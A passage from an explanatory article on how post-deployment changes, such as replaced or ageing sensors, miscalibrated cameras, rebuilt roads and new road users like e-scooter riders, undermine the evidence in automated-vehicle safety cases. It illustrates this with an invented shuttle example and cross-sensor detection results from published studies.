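# How changes after deployment undermine the safety cases of automated vehicles, and how the affected evidence is found and renewed

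## What a safety case claims and what it takes for granted

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that performs the whole task of driving within stated limits. A company that wants to run one on public roads has to show that it is safe enough, usually with a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Safety cases predate driverless cars, and standards and regulations require them in industries such as nuclear energy, medical devices and air-traffic control (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, 2025). In June 2026, a UN forum adopted the first global rules on driverless systems for road vehicles, which require manufacturers to demonstrate that their system poses no unreasonable risk and to keep monitoring it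 after deployment (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026).

The company collects most of its evidence before the vehicle enters service, but the case has to hold for years afterwards. During that time, towns rebuild junctions, new kinds of vehicle come on the market, mechanics swap sensors and brake pads wear down. A test report from before the launch may then no longer match the vehicle or the streets it drives on. Current guidance only partly deals with this. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) has a model argument whose top claim is that the system is sufficiently safe throughout its operational life. But the activities it describes all take place before deployment, and it leaves safety work during operation and maintenance out of scope.

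### Claims, evidence, assumptions and context

Nobody can test the statement "this vehicle is safe" directly, so a safety case divides it into smaller and smaller claims until each is narrow enough for a test, measurement or analysis to support it. The results of this work are the evidence. A safety case also relies on assumptions, which are conditions taken as true without being proved in the argument. The context specifies what a claim is about, such as which vehicle, which roads and which list of hazards.

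Engineers in many industries draw these arguments in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a diagram format developed at the University of York in the early 1990s. Its users now maintain the definition in the *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) of the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British association. A rectangle holds a claim, which the standard calls a goal. A circle, called a solution, refers to an item of evidence. A parallelogram holds a strategy, which briefly describes how the sub-claims together support the claim above them. Ovals marked A hold assumptions, and ovals marked J hold justifications, the author's reasons for a choice. Arrows with solid heads run from a claim to whatever supports it, and arrows with hollow heads run to its context, assumptions and justifications. The arrows must not form a loop, because a claim would then support itself.

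An author who draws two sub-claims under a claim asserts that if both are true, the upper one is true as well. A reader may dispute that, and SCSC is explicit that using the notation does not establish the truth of an argument. The rule about assumptions matters most for a system that will change. The standard defines an assumption as an "intentionally unsubstantiated statement". An assumption attached to a claim covers the whole argument beneath that claim, and the author need not repeat it lower down. An engineer who looks up one test report near the bottom of a large diagram may therefore miss that the use of the report depends on an assumption several levels up.

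In *The missing link*, Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) work through a detailed example of how test results for a perception component, the software that finds vehicles or pedestrians in sensor data, can support a claim about crashes. Their top claim sets an upper bound on the probability that the vehicle crashes because the component misperceived something. They then divide this bound among hazards. For a vehicle waiting to turn left across oncoming traffic, the share depends on how often that situation arises, how often the component misses or misplaces the oncoming car in a way that triggers the turn, and how often a crash follows. Another sub-claim is that the analysts have found every sequence of misperceptions that could cause the hazard. The whole argument assumes that all other components of the vehicle work as designed. An engineer can relax this assumption, for instance by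 allowing for a certain camera failure rate, but then has to account for that rate throughout the argument.

Some claims in a safety case are about things other than the vehicle's behaviour. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (Loba, Salem and colleagues, 2025) sorts the arguments for an automated vehicle into five groups: the product, the process that produced it, compliance with standards and laws, the context of the argument, and the soundness of the argument. A new sensor or a rebuilt road first affects the product and context arguments, though a poor process may explain why nobody foresaw the problem.

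### The operational design domain and the actual road

For an automated vehicle, the "stated environment" is its operational design domain (ODD), the conditions its driving system is designed for. CCAM Taxonomy's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2025) reproduces the standard definition, in which these conditions include environment, geography, time of day, and the presence or absence of certain traffic or road features.

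The conditions a vehicle meets on the road may differ from those described in its ODD. ISO 34503 uses a separate term, target operational domain, for the conditions in which an operator will actually run the vehicle. CCAM Taxonomy, an EU-funded glossary, notes in *Target operational domain (TOD)* (2024) that these may include conditions outside the ODD. BSI (2023), the British standards body, describes them as the real-world conditions that the system may experience during deployment. Usage is not settled, however, and CCAM Taxonomy's own ODD entry lists "target operational domain" as a synonym.

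In *Defining OD and Specifying ODDs*, Shakeri adds the current operational domain, meaning the conditions at one moment. Three road types (motorway, regional, rural) and two times of day give six combinations, and a vehicle on a regional road in daylight is in exactly one of them. If the vehicle's operational design domain (ODD) lists only the three daytime combinations, the vehicle leaves its ODD at nightfall even if it is parked.

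Real ODDs have far more than two attributes and still leave things out. *Evaluation of Remote Driver Performance in Urban Environment Operational Design Domains* (2025) notes that ODD definitions often rely on simplifications and also limit the scope of safety cases and testing. Traffic behaviour is one omission. WMG's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), a proposal to amend UN guidance on safety cases, adds traffic density and "dynamic element types", roughly kinds of moving road user, to the things that must not be new. It also adds traffic behaviour alongside traffic laws, because an ODD does not define it. Drivers on a route could therefore start overtaking a slow automated vehicle on the inside while every entry in its ODD stays correct. To address such gaps, Hawkins and colleagues split the top claim into operation inside the defined operating context and operation outside it,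 including unplanned excursions. They also ask for a separate argument that the context is defined well enough.

### Covariate and semantic shift

Distributional shift is a difference between the data engineers used to train or test a system and the data it receives in use. Machine-learning researchers write X for the inputs, such as camera images, and Y for the labels, such as "car" or "pedestrian".

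Covariate shift is a change in how inputs look or how often they occur, while the kinds of object stay the same. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes it as a change in the distribution of inputs, P(X), without a change in the distribution of labels for a given input, P(Y | X). For example, if testers photographed a street only in clear weather, fog will make pedestrians there stand out less from the background, but they are still pedestrians. Semantic shift is the appearance of kinds of object or event that were absent from training and testing. *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (Li, Kang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a kangaroo, which is missing from training sets of ordinary urban objects. A detector trained to recognise only cars, cyclists and pedestrians has no correct label for it. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set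 Recognition* (2024) treats the two shifts as independent, so a single input, such as a kangaroo in fog, can show both.

Li and colleagues share this vocabulary with the survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), but other papers use the terms differently. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) calls new classes "novelty" and reserves "semantic shift" for unfamiliar members of known classes, such as people in winter clothes when the detector was trained on summer images. In the more common usage, that example is covariate shift.

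A change in frequency is easy to overlook because no single image looks unusual. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, imagines a classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. Without either making a mistake, one tester measures an accuracy of 94% on 900 cats and 100 dogs, and another measures 86% on the opposite mix. With cats and dogs in the proportions found in Germany, about four to three, the accuracy is 90.7%.

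Salay and colleagues build the same dependence into their safety argument. For each condition that affects perception, they separate how often the component errs in that condition from how often the condition occurs. For missed pedestrians this amounts to

P(miss) = Σ P(miss | c) × P(c),

where the sum runs over conditions c such as daylight and dusk. Suppose a detector misses 0.1% of pedestrians in daylight and 1% at dusk. If 10% of encounters happen at dusk, it misses 0.19% overall. If the share at dusk rises to 30%, it misses 0.37%, almost twice as many, with the same detector and the same kinds of image.

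### A shuttle and its eight items of evidence

In an invented example, a town runs a driverless shuttle on a fixed six-kilometre loop between the railway station and the hospital. The shuttle drives at up to 30 km/h, only in daylight and never in snow. It carries cameras and a lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. When it stops and cannot resolve a situation, a remote operator in a control room takes over.

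Roughly similar services exist. The Straits Times' *Punggol residents to trial driverless shuttle service from Jan 12* (2026) described a ten-kilometre route in Singapore where the shuttles had driven over 10,000 km without incident, with a safety operator still behind the wheel. AviationPros' *Autonomous Shuttles Begin Driverless Airside Operations at Tallinn Airport* describes shuttles that follow predefined routes with no safety operator aboard and one remote supervisor per vehicle.

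The invented shuttle's safety case rests on eight items.

| Item | Evidence | Claim it supports | Assumption behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| E1 | Labelled test images for pedestrian detection | The shuttle detects pedestrians on its route | The images match what the cameras meet in service, in kinds of people and objects, in appearance and in proportions |
| E2 | Lidar range measurements | The lidar picks up obstacles far enough ahead | Every lidar in the fleet performs like the unit on the test bench, in the intended position and with a clean window |
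| E3 | Braking tests | The shuttle stops within the distance available | Tyres, brakes, load and road surface are no worse than in the tests |
| E4 | Simulation with a model of the sensors | The shuttle copes with situations too rare or dangerous to stage | The model reproduces the sensors now on the vehicle, and the simulated situations include those that matter on the route |
| E5 | Tests of sensor self-diagnosis | The shuttle notices a failing sensor and stops | Real faults resemble those the testers introduced, and the alarm thresholds suit the sensors on the vehicle |
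| E6 | A count of traffic on the route | Hazardous encounters are no more frequent than the risk calculation allows | Traffic keeps the volume, mix and timing it had during the count |
| E7 | Remote-operator drills | An operator resolves a stopped shuttle's problem in time | Workload, radio connection and types of call match the drills |
| E8 | A failure-free driving record | The shuttle as a whole rarely fails | Future driving resembles past driving in vehicle, route and conditions, and the record omits no failure |

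The items of evidence depend on one another. The engineers need the traffic count (E6) to weight the image results (E1), for the reason Wiesbrock gives. They tune the sensor model in the simulation (E4) to the lidar measurements (E2). Whether those measurements are good enough depends on the braking tests (E3). At 30 km/h, with half a second to react and a deceleration of 4 m/s², the shuttle stops in about 12.8 m. If worn tyres cut the deceleration to 3 m/s², it needs about 15.7 m. A lidar that reliably detects a pedestrian in dark clothes at 15 m is therefore adequate in the first case but not in the second, even though the lidar itself hasn't changed.

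The driving record (E8) rests on the broadest assumption, which covers the whole vehicle and everything around it, although the record may look like the most solid item because it comes from real roads. The Punggol trial service, for example, ran on weekdays from 9.30am to 5pm, so the kilometres it drove are weak evidence about driving on a Saturday night.

### Four ways the case can be wrong later

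The surroundings can change, for example when a school opens beside the loop. More children then cross, most of them at two times of day, so the traffic count (E6) and the weighting of the image results (E1) are out of date. If some of the children ride a kind of scooter that is missing from the test images, there is also semantic shift. The town has no particular reason to tell the shuttle company about these changes. The company may have to find out while operating the shuttle, for example through a safety performance indicator, which is a measured quantity with a threshold that the company has tied to a claim.

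Deliberate changes to the vehicle are easier to notice than gradual wear. A new model of lidar affects the range measurements (E2), the sensor model (E4) and the self-diagnosis tests (E5), and the driving record (E8) was collected with the old lidar. The replacement leaves a work order, which can start a change impact analysis, the procedure that finds which claims, assumptions and evidence a change may have made invalid. Tyres lose grip and lenses collect scratches a little each week without a work order, so there is no clear date when the braking tests stopped being valid for the shuttle.

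The operator can also extend the service without any change to the town or the shuttle. Running into the evening takes the shuttle outside its daylight ODD, and no item in the table covers evening service. Less obvious extensions also leave gaps in the evidence. Auve Tech, the developer of the Tallinn shuttles, is working on a system that would let one supervisor oversee several vehicles. If the invented shuttle's operator adopted such a system, the drills (E7) would no longer match the supervisor's job.

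Finally, the argument may have had a gap from the start. For example, patients in wheelchairs have always crossed at the hospital stop, but the test images contain no wheelchairs. The failure-free record (E8) may only mean that the shuttle was lucky or that someone stepped out of its way. Change impact analysis has no starting point here because nothing has changed. Adding images of wheelchairs is not enough to repair the case. If the people who chose the test set overlooked wheelchairs at a hospital, they may have overlooked other things, and a reviewer should ask what those are.

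A gap in the safety case is not always easy to distinguish from a change in the surroundings. When a detector trained on summer images first encounters winter coats, its surroundings have changed, but "gap" seems the fairer description because winter comes every year and the case could have allowed for it. The term is harder to justify for a type of vehicle that nobody sold when the case was written.

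### Why learned perception makes this harder

Engineers test a conventional part against a written requirement. They specify, for example, that the brakes must reach a certain deceleration on wet asphalt, and years later someone can read the requirement and check whether it still fits the route. Perception software that learns from examples often has no such requirement. Paterson and colleagues describe how developers replace detailed specifications with representative data sets, which then encode what the component must do. They have little alternative, because a single high-definition video frame holds over six million values and nobody can write down which combinations of them amount to a pedestrian. Engineers can still write some requirements for the detector, such as one cited by Salay and colleagues that pedestrians' positions be correct to within 50 cm. But the labelled images determine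 what counts as a pedestrian, in which clothes and in what light.

When the street no longer resembles those images, the result in E1 can stop being good evidence even though the camera, computer and software all work as designed. Self-diagnosis of the kind tested in E5 does not detect this, because no part has failed. The detector's own confidence scores are not a reliable warning either. Ferreira and colleagues list overconfidence among the basic problems of neural networks, which can give wrong outputs with high confidence. They also warn against treating all unfamiliar data as dangerous, since some of it is harmless and some familiar data still lead to mistakes. The shuttle's detector may well handle the schoolchildren's new scooters, but E1 cannot show that it does, so the company needs new tests to find out.

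## Tests of replaced and ageing sensors

Suppose the invented shuttle's lidar breaks in its third year and the manufacturer no longer sells that model. A mechanic fits the successor, which has more laser beams and a longer range. The street and the software have not changed, but the software now receives data unlike its training data, and nobody has tested it on the new data. Real operators face this too, since Waymo and Tesla have changed the sensors on their vehicles.

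To measure how much such a swap degrades performance, researchers have to change the sensor and keep everything else fixed. Comparisons between ordinary datasets don't do this. The benchmark in *The RoboSense Challenge* (2026), for instance, moves lidar detectors between types of robot, so viewpoint, motion, scan pattern and surroundings all change at once, and any of them could cause a low score. Better-controlled tests simulate one scene for several sensors, or mount several sensors on one car.

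Most tests of replaced and ageing sensors report mean average precision (mAP), a score from 0 to 100 averaged over classes such as cars and pedestrians. It rises as a detector finds more of the objects and gives fewer false alarms. Each benchmark has its own rule for when a detection counts as correct, so scores from different benchmarks are not directly comparable.

### One lidar in place of another

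A spinning lidar sends out laser beams at different vertical angles and records a point wherever a beam hits something. In *LiDAR-CS Dataset*, Fang, Zhou and colleagues (2023) simulated six lidars in identical scenes, each mounted 2 m above the ground. They produced 14,000 frames per sensor, trained detectors on half and tested them on the other half.

One detector, PV-RCNN, scored 72.0 when trained and tested on data from a 64-beam lidar, but only 27.5 when then tested on data from a 16-beam lidar. Some of that loss was unavoidable, because a 16-beam lidar records fewer points on each object, and even a PV-RCNN trained on 16-beam data scored only 46.3. The poorer sensor therefore accounted for 25.7 of the 44.5 points lost from the score, and the mismatch between the detector and its new data accounted for the other 18.8.

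The upgrade went worse. When Fang and colleagues tested the detector trained on 16 beams on data from the 64-beam lidar, its overall score fell from 46.3 to 17.7 and its pedestrian score from 22.6 to 5.1. Four of their five detectors lost at least a third of their score in the step from 16 to 64 beams. Fang and colleagues write that detectors trained at low resolution do comparably well at high resolution, which is roughly true of their step from 16 to 32 beams but not of the step to 64.

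The number of beams is a poor predictor of how well a replacement lidar will work with an existing detector. PV-RCNN trained on 64-beam data performed almost as well on a 40-beam lidar (70.6), which Fang and colleagues attribute to the two sensors' similar vertical angles.

Real lidars show the same effect as these simulated ones. For *CMD*, Deng, Ye and colleagues mounted a 32-beam lidar, a 128-beam lidar and a solid-state lidar (one without a spinning head) close together on one car and synchronised them to within a millisecond. A detector trained on the 32-beam lidar scored 26.6 on that lidar but 6.3 on the 128-beam one. A detector trained on the 128-beam lidar scored 26.4 on that same lidar, so nearly all of the loss came from the mismatch between the training and test sensors.

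Part of the mismatch came from different intensity scales. A lidar also reports how strong each reflection is, and the 128-beam unit used a scale from 0 to 512, while the others used 0 to 256. In the move from the solid-state to the 128-beam lidar, matching the two intensity scales raised the score from 6.9 to 17.1, while thinning out the points to match their density raised it only to 9.2. An engineer who compared the two data sheets for range and resolution could easily miss the difference in scale.

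Losses are smaller when the sensor layout changes but the kind of data stays similar. Tanaka, Tan and Yamashita (2025), in *Domain Adaptation for Different Sensor Configurations in 3D Object Detection*, used recordings from a robotaxi with one main lidar on the roof and smaller ones around it, and from a driverless bus with lidars at the front, rear and front corners. A detector trained on the taxi's recordings scored 53.1 on the bus's recordings, against 62.0 for one trained on the bus's own. This test is less strict than the other two because the vehicles drove separately, though in the same region of Japan, and did not record the same scenes.

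### Why a better sensor can lower the score

A pedestrian 1.7 m tall at a distance of 20 m takes up about 5° of a lidar's vertical view. A 16-beam lidar with beams 2° apart produces two or three lines of points across that pedestrian, and a 64-beam lidar with beams 0.4° apart produces about twelve. A person would find the pedestrian much easier to recognise in the 64-beam data. But a detector trained on the 16-beam data has only been given examples of pedestrians at 20 m with two or three lines, and nothing in its training shows that twelve lines can also be a pedestrian at that distance. Fang and colleagues hypothesise that detectors learn how the points are distributed rather than the real structure of the objects.

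Moving a lidar can have a similar effect to replacing it. In *MR-LiDAR*, Cui, Cao and colleagues (2026) put four lidars in turn on the same roadside bracket and drove the same kinds of target past them. They counted effective beams, meaning the beams whose vertical angle falls on the target. Raising the bracket from 1.5 m to 2.5 m cut the number of effective beams on a car 7.5 m away from 72 to 7 for both the 80-beam and 128-beam lidars. A cheaper 32-beam lidar dropped only from 12 to 9, so at 2.5 m it had more effective beams than either.

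This is because both expensive lidars concentrate 50 beams between the horizon and 5° below it, which is useful for seeing far down a road. Seen from a height of 1.5 m, a car 1.5 m tall at that distance extends from the horizon to about 11° below it, so it spans the dense band. From 2.5 m, the car extends from about 8° to 18° below the horizon, entirely below the band. The higher mount also widened the blind ring around the 128-beam lidar from a radius of 3.24 m to 5.40 m. This radius is the mounting height divided by the tangent of the steepest beam angle. Far from the sensor, the change in height made almost no difference.

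Cui and colleagues tested only roadside sensors, but the geometry would be the same on a vehicle. They also trained the detectors separately for each lidar, so their detection scores show each sensor's limits when the software fits it. Even then, one detector found 17% of the test cars at 20 to 40 m with 16 beams and 90% with 128. Moving a lidar on a fleet's vehicles without retraining the detector would also leave the software mismatched to the sensor's new position.

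### Cameras in a different place

Klinghoffer, Philion and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Viewpoint Robustness in Bird's Eye View Segmentation*, were early to test the effect of camera position on its own. In a driving simulator, they trained two models to draw an overhead map of the surrounding vehicles from one front camera's image. Then they tilted, turned or raised the camera in small steps. They measured the overlap between the drawn map and the true one as intersection over union (IoU), the shared area divided by the combined area. Tilting the camera by 10° cut one model's IoU by 17%.

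That model received the camera's position as an input, so it could in principle have corrected for the move. But it had learned to ignore this input because the position never varied in the simulated training data, so entering the new calibration values after a repair would not have helped. When trained on real data, in which calibration always varies a little, the model did use the input but still performed poorly with new positions. When the camera turned sideways, the other model's map turned by the same angle, so rotating the map back corrected much of the error without retraining.

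Embacher, Holtz and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Rendering for Sensor Adaptation in 3D Object Detection*, extended this kind of test to six cameras around the vehicle. They simulated every drive with two sets of cameras at once, one placed as on a sport utility vehicle (SUV) and the other 50 cm lower and more closely spaced, as on a subcompact car. The loss depended heavily on the detector's design. On the subcompact's cameras, StreamPETR scored 17.3 when trained on the SUV's cameras and 52.7 when trained on the subcompact's. BEVFormer scored 50.8 and 61.1 respectively.

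BEVFormer uses a fixed grid of positions around the vehicle and looks up each one in the images. StreamPETR keeps a list of possible objects and adjusts their positions step by step. Embacher and colleagues think these adjustments become fitted to the cameras used in training. StreamPETR's average position error doubled from 0.61 m to 1.22 m. Salay and colleagues cite a requirement of 0.5 m for pedestrians.

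The higher cameras had a better view because parked and passing cars blocked less of it, and detectors trained for them scored 3.4 points more on average than detectors trained for the lower cameras. But when Embacher and colleagues tested six detectors trained on the lower cameras with images from the higher ones, all six scored worse than they had with images from the lower cameras.

Klinghoffer and colleagues name the image signal processor, which turns raw sensor readings into a picture, as a separate source of mismatch, and they used simulation partly to keep it constant. A workshop also cannot assume that a sharper replacement lens will suit the detector better. *The Differentiable Lens* (2022) describes simulated lens designs adjusted together with a detector. On one set of driving images, a simple three-element lens improved from 33.0 to 33.3 in average precision, almost matching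 a four-element lens at 33.4. The gain is tiny, but it occurred even though the adjusted lenses focused light no better than the originals, or worse.

### What retraining recovers

The table gives mAP for five changes of sensor. Scores are comparable only within a row.

| Change | Detector trained for the new sensors | Old detector, unchanged | After adaptation | Method of adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
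| Lidar, 64 to 16 beams, simulated (Fang and colleagues) | 46.3 | 27.5 | 44.9 | Thin out the old training data to match the new beams |
| Lidar, 32 to 128 beams, real (Deng and colleagues) | 26.4 | 6.3 | 17.4 | Match density and intensity, add automatic labels |
| Lidar layout, taxi to bus, real (Tanaka and colleagues) | 62.0 | 53.1 | 61.8 | Retrain on a tenth of the labelled bus data |
| Cameras, SUV to subcompact, StreamPETR, simulated (Embacher and colleagues) | 52.7 | 17.3 | 44.8 | Re-render the old images from the new positions |
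| The same cameras with BEVFormer | 61.1 | 50.8 | 52.1 | The same |

A modest amount of labelled data from the new sensors seems to be the most dependable remedy. Retraining on a tenth of the bus recordings, at most about 1,300 frames, closed almost the whole gap. Fang and colleagues did about as well without any new labels, but their method only works when the new lidar has fewer beams than the old one, because an operator who upgrades cannot add lines that the old lidar never recorded.

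Labelling new recordings by hand is expensive, so engineers can instead have a detector label them and then train on its output. Tanaka and colleagues tried this with a larger detector as the labeller. The score on the bus fell slightly, from 53.1 to 52.0, while the score for pedestrians fell from 65.0 to 58.6. Deng and colleagues found that an established method of this kind reduced a score from 14.1 to 5.5 in the move from the solid-state to the 32-beam lidar.

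Re-rendering builds a three-dimensional model of each recorded scene and produces the images that the new cameras would have taken. It closed more than half of the gap on average, but almost none for one of the six detectors. It takes about an hour and a half of computing per scene, or roughly a thousand hours for the 700 training scenes. The earlier, simpler technique of Klinghoffer and colleagues recovered on average 14.7% of the IoU lost to a new camera position.

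A detector's average score over all classes can improve while its detection of pedestrians, the result that matters most for safety, gets worse. In the bus tests, the version with the best overall score (65.6) scored 62.6 on pedestrians, below the unadapted taxi detector's 65.0. Most of its overall gain came from recognising buses. The shuttle company's image tests (E1) support a claim about pedestrians, so an engineer who approved a retrained detector on its overall score could be approving one that is worse at finding them. Retraining also produces a different detector, so the old E1 results would come from a different sensor and different software from those on the vehicle.

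### Sensors that have really aged

As a sensor ages, its model number stays the same but its data slowly change. Far less is known about ageing than about replacement, partly because manufacturers publish little. Wan, Keen and colleagues (2025) note in *VALISENS* that few researchers have studied how to monitor the internal degradation of sensors, possibly because public data are lacking.

Their own result was mildly reassuring. They repeatedly heated and cooled automotive cameras under an industry standard for accelerated ageing and found no significant gradual loss of sharpness or calibration. But they describe these tests as initial, and they cite earlier studies in which cameras did lose sharpness or drift out of calibration. Heating and cooling also doesn't reproduce the effects of grit, stone chips and years of cleaning, which seem at least as likely to wear out a lens on the outside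 of a vehicle.

Insurance records also provide evidence about ageing sensors, at least for ordinary cars. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) is a US research body funded by insurers. Its *Crash avoidance features improve safety but complicate repairs* cites an affiliated institute's analysis of cars with Subaru and Honda crash avoidance systems. The reduction in insurance claims associated with these systems stayed essentially constant even in cars more than five years old. If the sensors had commonly become useless with age, the reduction should have shrunk.

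It is unclear how far this applies to the shuttle. Subaru's cameras sit behind the windscreen, which protects them and is kept clean by the wipers, while a lidar on a roof has neither advantage. A shuttle that runs all day also accumulates operating hours much faster than a family car. In addition, a driver can compensate for a weakened warning system without noticing the change.

### Cameras out of line after a repair

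Replacing a windscreen can change a camera's aim. IIHS researchers fitted a Honda Civic with a replacement windscreen whose camera bracket was misaligned. I-CAR's *Even One Degree Can Cause ADAS Failure* (2017), a notice from a US training body for repairers, gives the error as 1° and the effects as delayed automatic braking and inaccurate lane-departure readings. FenderBender's *IIHS Research Shows Risk of Uncalibrated ADAS Tech* (2018) also mentions both effects. Accounts of the braking result conflict, and the lane-departure fault is better supported. It is also plausible geometrically, since a 1° error shifts an object 50 m away sideways by almost 0.9 m, a quarter of the width of a typical lane.

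Track tests of a 2024 Nissan Altima produced more dramatic failures. Ascential Technologies' *The importance of ADAS calibration for collision prevention and road safety* (2025) compares the car's performance after careful calibration of its forward radar and camera and after deliberately poor calibration, including misaligned mountings. The poorly calibrated car failed criteria for lane-departure warnings, collision warnings, and automatic braking for both vehicles and pedestrians, all of which it consistently met after careful calibration. The white paper includes pictures of the car hitting a pedestrian dummy, according to Autobody News.

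Burke Porter, the Ascential brand that commissioned the tests, sells calibration equipment, so it has an interest in the result. The tests are still useful because they measure what a complete car does, while most sensor studies test only the detector. They show that bad calibration can disable automatic braking, but not how often ordinary repairs leave calibration that far off, because the testers chose the size of the error.

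### Simulated dirt, scratches and failing pixels

Instead of waiting for lenses to age, some researchers add the damage to images by computer. *RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications* (2020) covers faults from the lens to the image processor, including dead pixels, banding and a faulty colour filter. Most object detectors tolerated most scratches and dirt well, but blur, condensation, ice and strong changes in brightness severely impaired detection. A fault in just one camera was enough to impair detectors that compare images from two cameras.

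One plausible explanation is that scratches and specks spoil a small part of the image, while blur and condensation spoil nearly all of it. If so, the good results for scratches may not apply to a fixed route. The shuttle approaches the same crossing from the same direction on every lap, so people waiting there appear in about the same part of the image each time. A scratch in that spot would interfere with the view of the crossing every day but would hardly affect an average over thousands of varied images.

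Resistance to damaged images is also a poor guide to resistance to a moved camera. Xie, Kong and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking and Improving Bird's Eye View Perception Robustness in Autonomous Driving*, tested 33 camera-based models on simulated image faults at three levels of severity and found that models that use many earlier frames are significantly more robust. This makes sense for intermittent faults, because an earlier frame may be clean. When Embacher and colleagues moved the cameras, however, every earlier frame came from the same unfamiliar position. Models that use earlier frames still scored higher than their single-frame counterparts but lost slightly more from the move.

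All of this damage is synthetic, and a programmer chose its shape and strength. Ferreira and colleagues class such sensor faults as covariate shift and note that the remedies depend heavily on the amount of noise. A simulated test can find the level at which a detector fails, but somebody has to measure old cameras to learn whether a camera reaches that level in its third year or its tenth.

### How slow loss escapes self-diagnosis

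The shuttle's self-diagnosis tests (E5) depend on real faults resembling those the testers introduced. Testers tend to introduce faults that are easy to produce, such as a covered window or a disconnected laser, but a lidar that is slowly losing power behaves differently.

For an object that fills the laser beam, the light that returns to the lidar falls with the square of the distance. The greatest distance at which the lidar can detect the object therefore varies with the square root of the laser's power. In the earlier example, the lidar detects a pedestrian in dark clothes at 15 m and the shuttle needs 12.8 m to stop. If the laser loses 27% of its power, the range falls to

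15 m × √0.73 ≈ 12.8 m,

and the margin is gone. A loss of sensitivity in the receiver has the same effect. Haze on the window counts twice, because the light crosses it on the way out and again on the way back. A window that still lets through 85% of the light is enough to use up the margin.

A self-diagnosis that raises an alarm when the power has fallen by half would have passed every test with a covered window. But by then the range is down to 10.6 m, and between a loss of 27% and a loss of 50% the shuttle cannot stop in time for this pedestrian and nobody receives a warning. The lidar still returns a full picture of walls, parked cars and road signs, because they reflect more light than the pedestrian does. A check that compares each day with the day before would also miss the loss, since 27% over three years is about 0.025% a day. The detector's confidence scores cannot help, because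 the detector gives no score to a pedestrian it has not found.

Designers have reasons to concentrate on sudden faults. After their ageing tests showed no gradual loss, Wan and colleagues built their sensor monitor to recognise anomalies such as blockage by dirt, ice, fogging and permanent faults in the imager. They report over 97% accuracy, which is a good result for those faults but does not show how the monitor would respond to a gradual loss.

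A lower alarm threshold can take vehicles out of service unnecessarily. *SoilingNet* (2019), a study of dirt on car cameras, describes the simplest response as switching off every function whenever there is any dirt on the lens. That would stop vehicles from operating in ordinary rain, and the study argues for partly reducing functions instead. Engineers then need to know how much each kind of degradation harms detection. *Safety-Critical Camera Reliability Monitoring for ADAS via Degradation-Aware Uncertainty Pattern Analysis* (2026) tested a camera health score on twelve kinds of simulated degradation. The score's correlation with the detector's performance was 0.95 for haze and fog but only 0.25 for a partly covered lens, so the same score could go with good or poor detection, depending on what was wrong with the camera.

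### From detection scores to crashes

The cross-sensor tests score detectors on individual frames, but a vehicle acts on many frames in a row, so the scores don't measure the risk that it will hit someone. Suppose a detector misses a pedestrian in one frame out of ten. If the misses are independent, it will miss five frames in a row, which is half a second at a typical frame rate, about once in 100,000 times. If the misses have a common cause, such as a band of beams that passes over the person's head, it may miss all five almost every time it misses one. The mAP score is the same in both cases. Changing a sensor seems likely to produce misses with a common cause, because the mismatch is present in every frame.

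The score also counts mistakes that may not matter. If the detector mistakes a bus for a truck, the mAP falls, but the planner, the software that chooses the vehicle's path and speed, would probably brake for either. Much of the loss in the bus tests came from such mistakes or at least involved large vehicles, and the score for pedestrians barely depended on whether the detector had been trained on bus data.

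Most automated vehicles carry several sensors, and one may make up for another, but how well depends on how the software combines them. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for Multi-Modal 3D Object Detection under Asymmetric Sensor Degradation* simulates a lidar reduced from 32 beams to 8 alongside a healthy camera. It describes detectors that fuse the two as "notoriously brittle" when only one of them degrades. A detector that has always had good lidar data may have learned to rely on them, in which case the camera helps less than expected.

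The whole-vehicle evidence, from the Civic, the Altima and the insurance claims, concerns driver assistance with a person at the wheel. To estimate the shuttle's risk after a lidar swap, the company would need to know how often a pedestrian steps out within stopping distance, how often the lidar and the cameras both miss that person at the same time for long enough to matter, and what the planner does in the meantime. Published cross-sensor tests are relevant only to the second question, and they used other detectors on other vehicles.

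## Tests with new road users and changed roads

An automated vehicle can keep the same sensors and software for years while the streets it uses change. For example, children may start riding e-scooters to a new school beside a shuttle's route, a contractor may close a lane, or the town may move a crossing. Most tests of such changes measure a detector's performance separately for each kind of road user. A few drive real cars at dummies in unusual clothes.

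### E-scooter riders

A person on an e-scooter looks much like a person on foot, especially when a parked car hides the scooter. Apurv, Tian and Sherony built one of the first detectors for such riders in *Detection of E-scooter Riders in Naturalistic Scenes* (2021). Existing software found the people in an image, and a second network used a larger box around each person to classify whether they were riding a scooter. The second network was right more than 91% of the time, but the two steps together recognised about 75% of the riders.

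The method did much worse when riders were partly hidden. Gilroy, Mullins and colleagues (2022), in *E-Scooter Rider Detection and Classification in Dense Urban Environments*, tested it on 1,130 images in which obstacles hid 0% to 99% of the person, and it was right for 44% of them. Their own version, which enlarged the box further when its shape suggested that something hid the person's legs, was right for 60%. Nobody could recognise a rider who is 95% hidden, so these percentages are a poor guide to performance on an ordinary street, but they show how much the earlier result depended on a clear view.

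Most of the difficulty of detecting e-scooter riders disappears with enough training examples. For *MicroVision*, Rasch and Pai (2026) filmed the streets of Gothenburg for a year and labelled 5,091 e-scooter riders in 8,706 images. Their best detector scored 88.9 for e-scooter riders, 81.3 for cyclists and 62.9 for pedestrians. The pedestrian score was lower partly because many pedestrians were small figures in the background, but even among large objects the detector scored 95.0 for e-scooter riders and 86.9 for pedestrians. The test images came from the same city as the training images and were mostly taken in daylight and good weather, so a company elsewhere could not simply rely on these scores.

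Rasch and Pai left out mopeds and large cargo cycles because these were too rare and would have unbalanced the dataset. That is reasonable for a benchmark but a problem for a safety case, because a new kind of vehicle is rare at first and so tends to be missing from test sets while detectors have not yet been trained on it.

### Scores for rarer road users

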